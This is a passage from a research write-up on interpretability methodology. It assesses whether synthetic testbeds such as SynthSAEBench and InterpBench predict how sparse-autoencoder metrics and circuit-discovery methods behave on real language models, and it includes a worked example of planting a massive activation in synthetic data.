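- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, for example data in which all doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents linked to gender are deleted.

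The table gives each metric's rank correlation with MCC and, in brackets, the number of latents. The sparse probing correlations use tasks that combine features inside and outside the first 4,096.

| Metric | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.55 (1) | 0.65 (4) | 0.82 (16) |
| TPP | -0.03 (10) | 0.46 (100) | 0.60 (500) |
| SCR | 0.65 (10) | -0.15 (100) | -0.64 (500) |

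Sparse probing tracks feature recovery reasonably well. SCR looks acceptable with ten latents, but even then the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Tests on a language model gave similar results. Chanin trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and evaluated them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents, both TPP and SCR got worse as training continued, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With ten latents, SCR also declined for two of the four SAEs. This is the clearest case here of a failure in synthetic tests that also appears on a real model.

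A success on synthetic data is less reliable. When Chanin varied the synthetic data within reasonable limits, the correlation between SCR with ten latents and MCC ranged from 0.90 to -0.10. He ran each variant only once, so some of this range may be noise. Still, a researcher who happened to choose a favourable variant would have concluded that SCR was an excellent metric.

His audit also shows why transfer is hard to test. On Gemma 2 2B, he compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained from three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the SAEs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A small but real improvement on SynthSAEBench could therefore be impossible to confirm on a language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs whose directions or firing patterns stayed at or near random values scored almost as well on language models as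 fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing. If these scores barely depend on learned features, their agreement with a synthetic ranking is weak evidence that the ranking is right.

Chanin's training experiments all used Gemma 2 2B, in which PC1 hardly disturbs the ranking of latents, so they would probably have missed much of the trouble that massive activations cause in GPT-2 or Qwen.

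### Circuit discovery on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of their trained networks to compare five ways of finding a circuit. ACDC searches for a circuit by removing connections. Two versions of subnetwork probing learn which components or connections of the network can be switched off. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to connections, and the fifth method is EAP with integrated gradients. The researchers scored each method by how well it ranked connections inside the true circuit above those outside it.

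On InterpBench, ACDC was significantly better than every other method except EAP with integrated gradients. Ordinary EAP did poorly. Earlier tests, which relied mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. Gupta and colleagues see their result as an advance because the true circuits are known. They also call InterpBench a worst-case analysis, meaning a method that fails on it won't give faithful results on a state-of-the-art language model.

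Results for EAP cast doubt on this claim. In 2023, Syed, Rager and Conmy reported that EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did, whereas ACDC did better on InterpBench. Kramár and colleagues later found that ordinary attribution patching beat the alternatives they tested in Pythia models, judged by the measured effects of real patches. The 2023 ranking could be wrong because the hand-found circuits may be incomplete, but the Pythia comparison doesn't rely on a proposed circuit.

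Gupta and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because their networks had very small gradients, possibly as a result of training each one until it passed every intervention test. Small gradients would hurt ordinary EAP and subnetwork probing, which both rely on gradients, while integrated gradients can pick up larger slopes between the two activations. If they are right, the cause is a property that the testbed gained in training, and adding massive activations or sinks wouldn't correct the ranking. Researchers should therefore check a testbed for unusual properties before they look for missing structure.

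### Testbeds with planted structure

To test whether missing structure explains a gap between synthetic and real results, a researcher has to add that structure to the testbed. None of the testbeds discussed so far contains a massive activation, an outlier dimension or a positional curve planted to test a method, though other testbeds may. Tracr's fallback to BOS is a planted attention sink, but it is there to make compiled programs work rather than to test a method. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add features that lie on curves, as position does in GPT-2, but expect SAEs to be hard to evaluate on such data.

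Delisle and Tan came close to planting structure by strengthening an existing direction. They trained crosscoders on two identical copies of Pythia-1.4B activations, then again with the PC1 component doubled in one copy. Content FVU rose from 36.6% to 44.5%. It also rose with PC1 bypass, from 27.5% to 30.5%, even though the crosscoder doesn't have to reconstruct PC1 in that case. Part of the increase must therefore come from something other than reconstructing a larger PC1, probably the rescaling of the inputs before training. The activations also already had a dominant direction, so the experiment can't show what happens when one first appears.

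### A worked example

The calculation below shows how a researcher could add a dominant direction to data like SynthSAEBench's. It is an illustration, not an experimental result.

Take a random direction $v$ and add a spike of size $M$ along it to one sample in 128, as if each text had 128 tokens and only the first carried a massive activation. The other features stay as they are, with a total variance of about 770. If $p = 1/128$ is the share of samples with a spike, the variance that it adds along $v$ is $p(1-p)M^2$. To give PC1 the 93% share that it has in Pythia-160M, we need

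$$\frac{p(1-p)M^2}{p(1-p)M^2 + 770} = 0.93.$$

This gives $p(1-p)M^2 \approx 10{,}230$ and $M \approx 1{,}150$, about 41 times the length of a typical activation. If $v$ were a single coordinate, the spike would be a massive activation by Sun and colleagues' definition, since the other values in the vector are typically about 1 in size.

The dominance factor is then $1/0.07 \approx 14.3$, close to the 14.5 that Delisle and Tan measured in Pythia-160M. The table shows the resulting predictions for the two SAEs that explained almost the same share of the variance on the standard data, assuming that they reconstruct the spike well and everything else as accurately as before.

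| Quantity | Standard data | Data with the spike |
|---|---|---|
| PC1's share of the variance | About 1% | 93% |
| Content FVU divided by total FVU | About 1.01 | 14.3 |
| Variance explained by TopK, 20 active latents | 89.7% | 99.3% |
| Variance explained by BatchTopK, 100 active latents | 89.1% | 99.2% |

Both SAEs would look nearly perfect without having learned anything more about the original features. This part of the test can't refute the dominance factor, because the factor follows from algebra. A ratio far from 14.3 would only mean that an SAE had reconstructed the spike badly.

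The prediction about tiling could more easily fail. To test it, the researcher would train several TopK SAEs with 32 active latents, from different seeds, on data with and without the spike. There is no language model loss to measure, so they would rank latents by how much zeroing each one increases the reconstruction error. If Delisle and Tan are right, about 30 latents should share the spike, and these should rank highest but rarely recur in another SAE.

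A rough calculation shows why these latents would all rank above every original feature. Suppose 32 latents share the spike equally and each has a squared cosine of 0.03 with $v$. Each must supply $1{,}150/32 \approx 36$ along $v$, which requires a value of $36/\sqrt{0.03} \approx 208$. Setting one of them to zero adds about 43,000 to the squared error on samples with a spike, or about 340 averaged over all samples. Doing the same to a perfect latent for the most frequent ordinary feature adds only about $5^2 \times 0.4 = 10$.

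The true features are known here, unlike in a language model, so we can compare the tiles with them. The part of each tile perpendicular to $v$ should match no true feature. Even unrelated directions in this dataset have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with their nearest true direction, so the perpendicular parts should score close to that. Average feature recovery should hardly change, because 32 tiles make up less than 1% of a dictionary with 4,096 latents.

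The explanation would be in doubt if the SAEs reconstructed the spike accurately and their top latents still recurred as often as the rest. A dominant direction would then not be enough to cause the instability, and some other property of real massive activations would have to be involved. The explanation would also be in doubt if the top latents already failed to recur on the standard data, or if removing a random direction helped as much as removing $v$. If the top latents recurred only on the standard data and on data with $v$ removed, the spike would account for the difference.

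Adding a spike to one sample in 128 imitates GPT-2 better than Pythia-160M. Dropping the first position removes PC1's dominance in GPT-2, but in Pythia-160M it only reduces PC1's share of the variance from 92% to 88%, so other tokens must also have large values. To imitate Pythia-160M, the researcher could reduce the spike to 770 and also add it to one in 100 of the later samples. PC1 would still account for about 93% of the variance, and about 88% without the first positions.

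### Structure that nothing uses

In this example, an SAE only has to reconstruct the spike, but in a trained model, later layers may depend on it. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 component in the middle layer with its average, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 3.00 to 3.19 in Gemma-2-2B. Using a separate average for each position left Llama's loss unchanged at 2.60, while Qwen's still rose to 4.44. Synthetic activations can't reproduce these differences because they don't feed into later layers. Researchers can therefore use them to test reconstruction scores and the stability of latents, but not whether a latent affects a model's output.

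Adding a spike to a working network wouldn't be enough either. If a researcher wrote the same huge vector to the BOS token of an InterpBench model and no later component used it, deleting the vector would change nothing, so a method that ignored BOS would be correct. The same method would be badly wrong on LLaMA2-13B, whose performance collapses without its massive activations. Removing normalization from GPT-2 is the reverse approach, since it starts from a model that uses the structure, but the model changes as it learns to work without it.

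A testbed for attribution methods would need components that use the added structure. Ran-Milo's trigger task could be a starting point, because small softmax networks learn to solve it with an attention sink that the task requires. A researcher could replace the BOS token's contribution in such a network, measure how much the output changes, and check whether a gradient estimate predicts that change.
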